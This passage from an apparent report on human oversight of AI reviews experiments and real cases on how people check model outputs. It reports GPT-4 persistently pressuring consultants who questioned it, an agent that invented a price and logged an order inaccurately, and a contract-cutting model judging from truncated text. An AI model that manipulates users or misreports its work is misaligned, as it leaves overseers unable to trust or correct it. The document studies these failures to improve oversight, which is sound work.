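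Three other doctors, who did not know which group each physician was in, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The physicians with sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

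Those averages understate the effect of the planted errors because they include the three cases with sound advice. If the physicians did as well on those cases as the other group, their first choice was correct in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. The averages also include physicians who never saw the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

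Still, 62% is much better than the radiologists did in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment when they were shown wrong grades. Even the most experienced of them were then right less than half the time. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the trial doesn't support the idea that doctors simply copy what a fluent model writes. The trial also can't show whether the training helped, since every physician had it, or whether flawed advice was worse for the physicians than no advice, since every group received advice.

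An earlier trial found the opposite weakness. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians diagnosed cases either with conventional resources alone or with access to a language model, and the model made no significant difference. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that the model had performed well by itself. So the physicians either failed to get good answers out of it or set aside some that were right. An overseer who sets aside right answers has an F that is too high. The same paper notes that most of the randomised evidence comes from written cases. Doctors may treat advice differently in a consultation, where they are still gathering information when they receive it.

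This evidence does not settle whether fluent prose causes more automation bias than a bare label. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes this concern as plausible but not directly tested in the studies it found. Kim and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a direct test because it compared the same answers with and without prose, but it used trivia questions, which are very different from diagnosis.

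### Arguing with the model

An expert who doubts a model's answer will probably question the model about it. Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues studied such exchanges in *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025). Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes the results for 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's suggestions. They were probably a subset of the 244 consultants that Stackpole reports in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026).

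The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the rhetoric in the replies. When a consultant asked for clarification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 first gave more statistics to support its original conclusion. After further questions, its replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion did not change. If the consultant kept going, the replies mixed claims to credibility, logical arguments and appeals to partnership, and the exchange began to resemble a sales pitch. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

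Stephen Downes, a writer on learning technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may have no correct answer. The second objection is more serious. A good adviser should defend a sound recommendation against a mistaken challenge, and without knowing which brand was the right choice, nobody can count how often the model talked a consultant out of a valid doubt. The study is good evidence of what GPT-4 wrote when challenged, but much weaker evidence that its replies made decisions worse.

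Language models can also abandon an answer because someone disputes it, as ChatGPT sometimes did with Kim and colleagues' 16 participants. In the second half of those sessions, the researchers suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling the model it was wrong. Participants then ended up with the same answer as before in 44 of 47 tasks. Their confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in 8. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the recruiter shouldn't judge a "not recommended" verdict by whether the model's answer changes under questioning. Going back to the CV is a better use of the time.

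### Records of an agent's steps

Some language models now work as agents, carrying out tasks through a web browser or other software. An agent that screens applicants might open each CV, look up qualifications and fill in a spreadsheet. The person who checks the result usually gets a record of the steps, often with screenshots.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues report three studies of such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that lets the user edit its plan, approve its actions or take over the browser.

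The first study looked at how people use the existing record. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participant and agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed. In another task, the agent's log recorded three items added to an online food order, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed two. Participants also found the record long and repetitive, so several looked only at the final answer unless it seemed odd.

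The second study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the sequence of actions. A written summary linked its statements to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer, marked those the agent had met, and listed the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

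Participants' written comments about their mistakes are more informative. Half of them, at some point, accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. One explained that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But good and bad runs can both follow a sensible plan. The right way to do the task is to visit the aquarium's website, find the prices and multiply them by the number of visits, and the agent that made up a price followed those steps. Its error was inside one step, so a summary of the steps hides it. The heatmaps on chest X-rays failed for much the same reason, since they highlighted the chest for both real findings and false alarms.

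For the third study, the researchers built a display around the specification and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary record and four with the new display, and half of the answers were wrong. The paper's averages imply these counts:

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
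| Correct answers rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display thus caught no additional errors. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because participants stopped rejecting two correct answers.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect was 0.18 on accuracy, −0.65 on the time taken to catch an error, and 0.85 on confidence after missing one.

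Samples of 12 are too small to support much of this. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could have made people moderately less accurate or much more accurate. The interval for time, −1.54 to 0.12, also includes zero. The interval for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero, and that comparison is based on 11 missed errors per display, some of them missed by the same person. It also covers only one of several subgroups the researchers examined. Small studies are better at showing how people make mistakes than at measuring how often they do, so the accounts of reasonable-looking plans are probably the most dependable result, although eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

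The finding on confidence is more believable because Kim and colleagues found something similar with 308 people. It also has a fairly obvious cause. The researchers wrote the display's notes by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. To the reviewer, the tick looked like an independent check, but it only repeated the agent's claim. An employer that asks a screening agent to tick off the job requirements for each applicant would have the same problem.

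However, participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden a real difference between the displays. Few people would bother to check output this way at work, as several participants admitted.

### Evidence for and against each option

A more promising design gives the reviewer arguments both for and against the model's answer. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on people reporting illegal posts. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, users who report a post must explain why it is illegal, which is difficult without legal training.

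The 450 participants, all living in Germany, read a simulated feed of 12 posts. Two posts were illegal under German law, for example because they incited a crime or advertised drugs, and participants had to choose the legal provision that each one broke. A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one suggested provision, already highlighted, with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with no provision highlighted. For each person with AI help, the advice was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

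| Display | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

This is the largest improvement in error-catching in any of these experiments. It was not free. People took a median of 236 seconds with the arguments and 204 with the single suggestion when the advice was right. They may also have been slightly less accurate in those cases, though the difference could be chance. Taking both rows at face value, the designs come out equal at the error rate p for which

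0.867(1 − p) + 0.46p = 0.82(1 − p) + 0.74p

which is about 14%. For a system that errs more often than that, the arguments produce more correct reports. For a more accurate one, the single suggestion might do as well or better.

The benefit also depended on the kind of error. It was greatest when the AI favoured a wrong but closely related provision, and these errors also did the most harm under the conventional design. The benefit was still substantial when the favoured provision was too broad. When the provision had nothing to do with the post, people usually noticed with either display, and the arguments had little or no estimated benefit.

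The result is harder to interpret because one display both offered counterarguments and lacked a highlighted answer. Its arguments were also lopsided, since the researchers gave the wrong provision the stronger support and some of the others little more than placeholder text. The missing highlight may therefore explain much of the result. An employer could easily test this by removing "not recommended" from the top of each file and letting the recruiter read the points on both sides first.

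Participants made better decisions, but the explanations they wrote for their reports were no better with either display than without AI, according to ratings by two trained annotators. This matters whenever a person must later defend the decision. A recruiter who catches more bad verdicts with such a tool might still write the rejected applicant an explanation no better than before.

### Displays that helped, and the age of the models

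The displays that helped people reject wrong answers gave them possible evidence against the answer, whether a working link, a visible contradiction or an argument for another option. A fluent explanation and a checklist built from the agent's own record could provide little such evidence, and they increased people's confidence more than their ability to find errors.

All of this evidence involves older models. The consultants used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Kim and colleagues took their explanations from GPT-4o in the summer of 2024, and the physicians in Pakistan saw recommendations from the same model a year later. The newest model named in any of the studies is GPT-5, from 2025, which ran the agent in the last of the three studies of agent records.

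In experiments where researchers planted the errors, the model's age probably makes little difference to how people respond to a given wrong answer. But a newer model will make fewer mistakes and is likely to leave fewer contradictions for a reader to notice. In the experiments on trivia, agents and illegal posts, about half of the answers people judged were wrong, so the earlier warning that people overlook rare errors applies here too.

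## Records and interviews from systems in use

At work, overseers usually have more cases than any experiment gives them, and their mistakes can cause other people to lose a benefit or a job, or harm them more seriously. Audits, inquiries and logs show what overseers do under those conditions. They seldom show what the same people would have done with output they could interpret, because organisations rarely compare a system's use with and without interpretable output. Still, these records often contain enough detail to judge whether overseers failed to understand the output or lacked the time, authority or incentive to act on what they understood.

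### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The software gave each of 24 answers a score from 0 to 8 and added up the scores. Eight answers came from existing records and 16 from an interview. People with more than 22 points went into the second profile and those with more than 59 into the third, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* The third profile shut people out of most training and subsidised work. They could not appeal, so their main protection was the adviser, who could change the profile.

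Advisers changed 0.58% of profiles, according to ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. At that rate, an adviser with the average caseload of 234 people would have changed one or two profiles. Later research found a higher share, but still below 4%. Ignorance of the option was probably not the main reason for the low rate, since 49.3% of advisers had used it at least once.

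The procedure discouraged changes. Advisers had to type a justification into a system that the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it registered every change. Advisers also had little time, as the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each required question.

Opacity also played a part, but only because the ministry refused to publish the scoring until a court ruled against it in 2016. Anyone could have followed the addition. The ministry had also set the formula to divide the unemployed in fixed proportions, at first aiming for 60% in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. The formula did not estimate anyone's chances of finding work, so an adviser who took "third profile" as a measure of someone's prospects misread it.

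Advisers also changed results in ways that the 0.58% does not count. They entered the interview answers themselves, and the 22 listed obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One adviser described ticking "too much competition" for people whose real problem was having no address. Some advisers made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

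A low rate of changes does not prove that oversight failed, because nobody recorded how many profiles were wrong. But GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that in an official evaluation, 44% of job-centre staff called the tool useless in their everyday work. Some of them presumably left profiles unchanged despite having little faith in them. Pressure from outside the job centres ended the tool's use. The digital rights group Panoptykon campaigned against it, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that its legal basis was unconstitutional, and the government withdrew it the following year.

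*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on the advisers' oversight under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Publishing the formula would have changed part of the technology, but it would not have lengthened the interviews or removed the need to justify every change to the ministry.

### Scores that people had not learned to read

In the Basque Country, lack of understanding seems to have been a more direct cause. When someone reports violence by a partner, the police fill in a scale of 20 weighted items, such as threats with weapons, and add up the points to get a level of risk. Judges see the result when they decide on protective measures. *Judging the Algorithm*, by Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García-Marcos, reports that judges have too little training to read these scores. The police reportedly lacked that training too.

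A judge can read the scale in a few minutes, but, like the bank's lending formula, it does not show how often it is wrong. In its developers' data, roughly half of the severe cases scored below the cut-off for high risk. Suppose 250 of 1,000 reported cases are severe, and the scale misses half of them and wrongly flags a fifth of the other 750. Then 725 cases fall below the cut-off, and 125 of these, about one in six, are severe. A judge who reads a score below the cut-off as a sign of safety could leave someone in danger. An hour's training and a table of error rates would help, and neither requires a new interpretation tool.

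The Basque study relies heavily on one judge's experience, so it is better evidence of how a score can mislead a court than of how often it does. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses a more informative source, verbatim transcripts of child-welfare caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to past records and to particular risk factors.

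These caseworkers had some idea of how the score worked and used that knowledge to defend their own view. That could be good oversight, if the old records were misleading, or a way to dismiss an unwelcome score. Eiermann and colleagues call it rationalising, which suggests that the explanation may have come after the decision. An overseer who knows a system's general weaknesses can use them to argue against any of its outputs, including the correct ones.

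The clearest case of harm from not understanding a system is Boeing's 737 MAX, which had software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. The EDPS attributes the two fatal crashes of 2018 and 2019 partly to limited transparency and inadequate training, which left pilots struggling to override the software in an emergency. The pilots had the authority and the motive to intervene, but they also needed to know what the software did and how to stop it. A manual and a simulator could have taught them this.

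### A rule that anyone could check

Australia's Robodebt scheme had readable rules, but they were not enough for good oversight, which would have ended it within months. Australians on benefits report their earnings every two weeks. The scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015, took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as the earnings for each fortnight. If the average was higher than the person had reported, and they could not prove otherwise, the software calculated a debt.

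A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose their job and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings for those 13 fortnights. The scheme would average their income over the whole year and attribute A$1,000 to each fortnight, so it could demand repayment of benefits to which they were fully entitled.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that its method of calculating debts might not be lawful. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior officials that the scheme was producing debts people did not owe. Tribunal members overturned individual debts, but the department did not appeal against these decisions or change the method. The government did not concede in court until November 2019 that a debt calculated from averages alone was unlawful.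 By then it had wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people for a total of about A$1.7 billion.

The government had already counted Robodebt's expected savings in its budget, so officials who accepted the criticism of the scheme would have had to explain where the money would come from. Robodebt is an imperfect test of oversight by an individual, because it also removed most of the checks that staff used to make before raising a debt. Staff had often contacted the employer, but under the scheme the recipient had to find old payslips. The case is still strong evidence that understanding a system does little good when the people who understand it cannot stop it.

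Oversight of the British exam algorithm of 2020 had a similar weakness. Ofqual set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Better access to the calculation would have given its members more to object to, but it would not have increased their influence.

### A language model that reviewed contracts

Language models produce output that looks like the work of a careful reader. In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica described a tool that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had built for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). A software engineer with no background in health care or government wrote instructions for a general-purpose model to decide which contracts the VA could do without. The model marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable",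 meaning suitable for cancellation.

The model received only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or a few pages, and contracts can be far longer. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The model also had to judge whether the department's own staff could do the work, but its instructions included no information about who those staff were or what they could do.

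The department told ProPublica that its employees reviewed the contracts before any cancellation, and the engineer agreed that nobody should act on the tool's output alone. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. It could not establish how many cancellations resulted from the tool, or how many of the tool's outputs the reviewers rejected.

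Finding these faults did not require an advanced interpretation tool. A reviewer could compare $34 million with the price on the contract. The engineer could have told reviewers in one sentence that the model had seen only the opening pages, which would have given them good reason to distrust every verdict on a long contract. Information about a model's setup is much easier to obtain than an account of what happens inside the model, and it probably matters more in a case like this.

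The reviewers also had little time and an incentive to accept cancellations. A presidential order of February 2025 gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts, with the stated aim of reducing spending. A reviewer who saved a contract was working against that aim, even if canceling it would have been a mistake.

### Developers and their software agents

Software developers are about as well placed as anyone to check a language model's work, because they can read the code an agent writes, run it and undo it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used such agents at work, 16 of them several times a week.

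The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed files it must never delete, wrote standing instructions, agreed a plan with it and divided the job into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched the agent as it worked, although most agents display a running account of their reasoning. One developer said of the steps between the plan and the result, "I don't care what it does in between." Another had found that correcting an agent halfway through seldom worked, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

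When the agent had finished, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agreed plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

The first resembles the mistake in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiments, where people missed an invented price among a sensible series of steps. The last makes overseers depend most on the agent where they are least able to correct it. One developer, who had released a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

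The developers struggled mainly with the volume of code and the time it took to read, which gradually made the code hard to understand. Several found the agent's code harder to follow than their own because they had not written it. One spent a long time working out how to change something as small as a font size. They also had to review the code again after every correction by the agent, since it might have altered other parts of the program. An employer that gives its staff too little time to read can therefore leave them unable to understand what they are supposed to oversee, even though the output is neither secret nor beyond human understanding.

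Some developers did keep up thorough checks. One read and approved every line because colleagues would ask in meetings exactly how the code worked. But participants let agents build prototypes with little scrutiny. The same people thus oversaw the same kind of output quite differently, depending on what was at stake and who would ask questions later.

The interviews rely on developers' own accounts of what they did, and nobody counted the errors they missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when participants were giving agents fairly small tasks. Skipping an agent's running account of its work may be reasonable for a task that takes a few minutes but much riskier for one that lasts all day.

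### How often people approve an agent's request

Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. This gives the user a formal veto at every step and leaves a record of how they use it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. The company cited this rate as a reason for introducing a mode in which a separate model screens the agent's actions and the user sees fewer requests.

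The rejection rate alone does not show whether a user is catching harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 would do damage, and the user rejects 70. Those 70 might include all of the harmful requests or none of them. A company could plant harmful requests to distinguish careful users from those who press "yes" without reading. An employer could test a recruiter in a similar way by adding known errors to the recruiter's workload.

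People seem to change how they oversee an agent as they get used to it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong. That may be better oversight, provided that the errors are visible in what the user is watching.

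### One scientist and a team of agents

A record from a physics laboratory shows which errors a person in that position notices. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in which one scientist directed a team of language-model agents at a powerful X-ray source in New York State. A lead agent passed the scientist's instructions to specialist agents, which controlled the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and plotted the results. The researchers kept every message, and a language model later traced who had introduced, noticed and repaired each error.

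| Session | Specialist agents' errors that the scientist caught | Lead agent's errors that the scientist caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 24 (12%) | 12 of 53 (23%) |
| 2 | 8 of 64 (12%) | 4 of 73 (5%) |
| 3 | 15 of 57 (26%) | 11 of 64 (17%) |

Agents caught the rest. The log contains only errors that somebody eventually noticed, so these percentages are not the H of the signal detection condition. If another 57 errors by the specialist agents went unnoticed in the third session, the scientist caught 13% of the true total. A low percentage is not necessarily a bad sign, since the scientist cannot catch an error that an agent has already corrected. The rise to 26% is only just larger than chance might produce.

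The kinds of error are more informative than the numbers. In the third session, the scientist wanted the instrument to be able to move in steps as small as 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. But the scientist saw on the map of results that the measurements still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and a specialist agent then found and corrected the fault in the program. A faithful account of the lead agent's reasoning would not have exposed this, because the setting was correct but had no effect. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, and that the software had reported orientations where the data contained no real signal.

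In each of these cases, the scientist knew what a sensible result should look like and had a picture to compare with it. The agents more often found problems through the code and logs. They also caught 19 of the scientist's 21 recorded errors, such as a value wrong by a factor of ten.

The scientist could hardly have read everything the agents wrote. In the third session the agents produced about 2.6 million tokens of text, and the scientist about 6,000. Reading the agents' text at an ordinary speed would take more than 100 hours, but according to the paper all three sessions together lasted a little over 50. An overseer of such a team has to choose what to look at, so a good plot may be more useful than a complete and truthful transcript.

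One scientist at one instrument is a narrow basis for general claims, and this scientist was an expert with a strong interest in getting the experiment right. The labels are also uncertain. A person checked 21 of the traced corrections and found 18 correct in every detail. Luthra and colleagues therefore rely on overall proportions rather than any single label.

### What overseers ask for

Records of this kind rarely include the overseers' own views on what would help. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) sought these views in four workshops with 12 people who had experience marking students' work. Each group first had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marks for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. The participants then discussed what they had needed and drew their ideal software on paper.

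Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and realised they could not finish. Some then looked for the cases where a check would matter most, such as students close to failing or answers with full marks or none. One participant, who concentrated on students who might fail because of an AI error, found the work more satisfying than the others did.

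The groups asked for four things: a clear account of their role, insight into what the AI could do and how it reached its marks, work that made a real contribution, and contact with other people. The request for insight into the AI affected the others. One participant found it hard to concentrate on overseeing the system because they knew so little about it. Without a way to tell where the AI was weak, they fell back on marking, the job they knew. A confidence score for each answer would have let them begin, as another participant put it, "where they need me most".

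Several of the groups' ideas concerned the task more than the model. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark, because it tempted them to mark everything again. One group separated finding errors from correcting them. Others wanted reminders to take breaks, or a limit on session length. An employer using a closed model could adopt most of these ideas without the supplier's help.

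The participants were students and researchers who tried the task once, and Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors the participants found or test the designs. Some of the requests might make oversight worse. Two groups wanted the AI to have a friendly character, in one case a dancing penguin. Several participants hoped to share responsibility with the AI as they would with a colleague. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may increase bias. People who oversee a system all day have good reason to want company, but it would be safer to get it from another marker than from the system whose marks they are checking.

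## Checking an output without understanding the model

The markers in that workshop ran out of time because checking a mark meant marking the answer again. Some outputs are far easier to check than to produce, and an overseer may not need to interpret the model to check them.

### A proof that a program can check

The clearest case is in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took Wiles a year to repair. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a version of the proof that a computer could check.

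The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which every step has to follow from axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step regardless of how the agents found it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model will have to try again.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that about an hour and a half before the agents finished, one of them found that it had approved a false lemma. Even if the agents had kept believing the lemma, Lean's kernel would have rejected any attempted proof of it.

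Hardly anyone will read the proof, which is 13 million lines long. At five seconds a line, reading it would take about two years without a break. Claude itself judged it "not readable as mathematics". Yet there is very good reason to believe it, and that reason doesn't depend on understanding either the model or the proof.

People still had to check the proof as a whole, because the agents' platform had tested each theorem separately, on the assumption that the theorems it depended on were correct. Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems in a single project, whose build would fail if the proof used any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. An outside tool replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel, and an independently written version of the kernel also accepted it.

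The list of axioms matters because proof software has bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a security firm's post, presents a very short false proof that Lean accepted. The proof exploited a function that gave one result in Lean's logic and another when compiled. This mismatch produced a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The bug was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days. Even before the fix, a careful user could have spotted the trick because the proof listed a fourth axiom, which amounts to trusting the compiler.

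### Whether the proof is of the right thing

The only mathematics that people at Anthropic wrote for the proof was the one-line statement of the theorem, which was also the only part of the work the kernel could not check. If the statement had allowed zero among the numbers, it would have been false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. If it had required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, it would have been true but worthless, because no number meets that condition, and the kernel would have accepted a proof of it. To guard against such mistakes, the team had an outside tool compare the line with a reference version.

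Writing down the right statement to prove is much harder for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program odd inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 such tests. The proofs establish that each test program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on every possible input under 64 megabytes. Testing could not establish this, because nobody could run all the inputs.

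The proofs apply to a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system, and they do not rule out other bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes one important kind, in which software breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for; for example, a payroll program may pay everyone twice without ever crashing.

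Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes the specification, the exact statement of what the software should do. Their employer sells verification services, but the argument is sound. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system has been formally verified, because people use the term to mean such different things.

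An employer might ask for a proof that its recruitment software never shortlists anyone without the required forklift licence, but a program that shortlists nobody would satisfy this. The employer might also ask for a proof that the software deletes the surname before the language model receives the CV, but the applicant's email address may still contain it. Both guarantees would be worth having once somebody had noticed these gaps, and a recruiter is probably more likely to notice them than a programmer. But nobody can prove that the software shortlists the applicants who would do the job best, because nobody can define that formally.

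### Lists that contain the right answer nine times in ten

Statistical checks don't need a formal statement, only past cases with known answers. One of them, conformal prediction, turns a model's single answer into a list that contains the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose a tool assigns each applicant's last job to one of 20 occupations, and the employer accepts that the list will miss the right occupation 10% of the time. The method works like this:

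1. Collect 99 past jobs that the model did not see in training, and have people establish the right occupation for each.
2. Give each job a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right occupation. A high score means that the model was far off.
3. Sort the scores and take number (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, counting from the smallest, as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new applicant, list every occupation whose score is no higher than 0.8, which means every occupation to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%.

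The recruiter sees two occupations if the model gives 55% to "warehouse supervisor", 30% to "logistics clerk" and small probabilities to the rest, but only one if the model gives a single occupation 95%.

If the new case resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 scores. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the right occupation is on the list. This guarantees that the list contains the right occupation at least 90% of the time, on average.

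This argument does not depend on how the model works, or even on whether its probabilities are accurate, although a poor model produces longer lists. A company that rents a closed model and cannot see its probabilities could instead use the share of repeated runs that gave each answer.

### Experiments with such lists

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the lists help people. Each of the 450 participants did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. A third worked without help, another third always saw the model's three most likely answers, and the rest saw conformal lists, calibrated to contain the right answer about as often as the three-answer lists did.

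| Task | Average length of the conformal list | Gain in accuracy over lists of three, in standard deviations | More accurate: people with conformal lists or the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.7 | 0.5 | People with lists |
| Emotions | 2.5 | 0.4 | Model alone |
| Names | 1.8 | 0.7 | Model alone |

All three gains were statistically significant. The lists helped most when they contained a single answer. Participants without help tended to do worse on the cases that produced long lists, so an overseer could use the length of the list to decide where to spend time.

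The last column is less encouraging. On the emotion task, people with conformal lists were right 59% of the time and the model alone 67%, so an employer interested only in accuracy would have done better using the model alone. The lists also tended to make people less accurate than they were without help on kinds of object that the model recognised badly. Cresswell and colleagues showed participants the right answer after every response, which gave participants a chance to learn when to trust the lists. A recruiter would not get that feedback.

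Others have tried a stricter design, in which the system decides alone when its list of possible answers has only one, and a person must choose from the list when it has several. Sterz and colleagues cite research that found higher accuracy on some tasks when people had to choose from the list. In a high-risk use, however, the cases the system decides alone could count as automated decisions under data protection law.

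It is also unclear what a person should do with a list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes the best use of one as "underdefined", and contrasts this with well-calibrated probabilities, for which the theory of good use is clearer. A list of two occupations doesn't show which is likelier, so a recruiter who leans slightly towards one cannot tell whether the model's estimates favour the other, or by how much.

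A list is of little use for a yes-or-no verdict. It can contain "recommended", "not recommended" or both, and a recruiter who gets both learns only that the model's prediction is uncertain.

The guarantee is also an average across all applicants. Suppose a tenth of them have translated CVs. If the lists contain the right occupation for 54% of that group and 94% of everyone else, the overall rate is still 90%. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold within subgroups. The employer can calibrate the method separately on translated CVs, but it needs at least nine with known answers. With eight, the formula gives (8 + 1) × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, so the method would need a ninth score when there are only eight.

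### What 300 trials without an error show

The simplest check is to run the system on cases with known answers and count the errors. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in 300 trials is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A system that errs in 1% of cases has about a 4.9% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. An operator who sees no errors in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. A bank that uses such a system to decide 200,000 applications a year could still be getting 2,000 of them wrong.

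As a rule of thumb, if no errors are found, the limit is 3 divided by the number of trials. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error, and a single error among 300 raises it to about 1.6%. The limit for a subgroup can be far higher. If only 10 of the 300 CVs were translated, finding no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to 26% on translated CVs.

The trials have to be independent and typical of future cases. Three hundred CVs in the same format from one recruitment agency are much weaker evidence than 300 from a wide range of sources. The results apply only to the version of the model that the employer tested. A company that rents a closed model can still run the test, because it requires no access to the model's internals and no help from the supplier.

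### The applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

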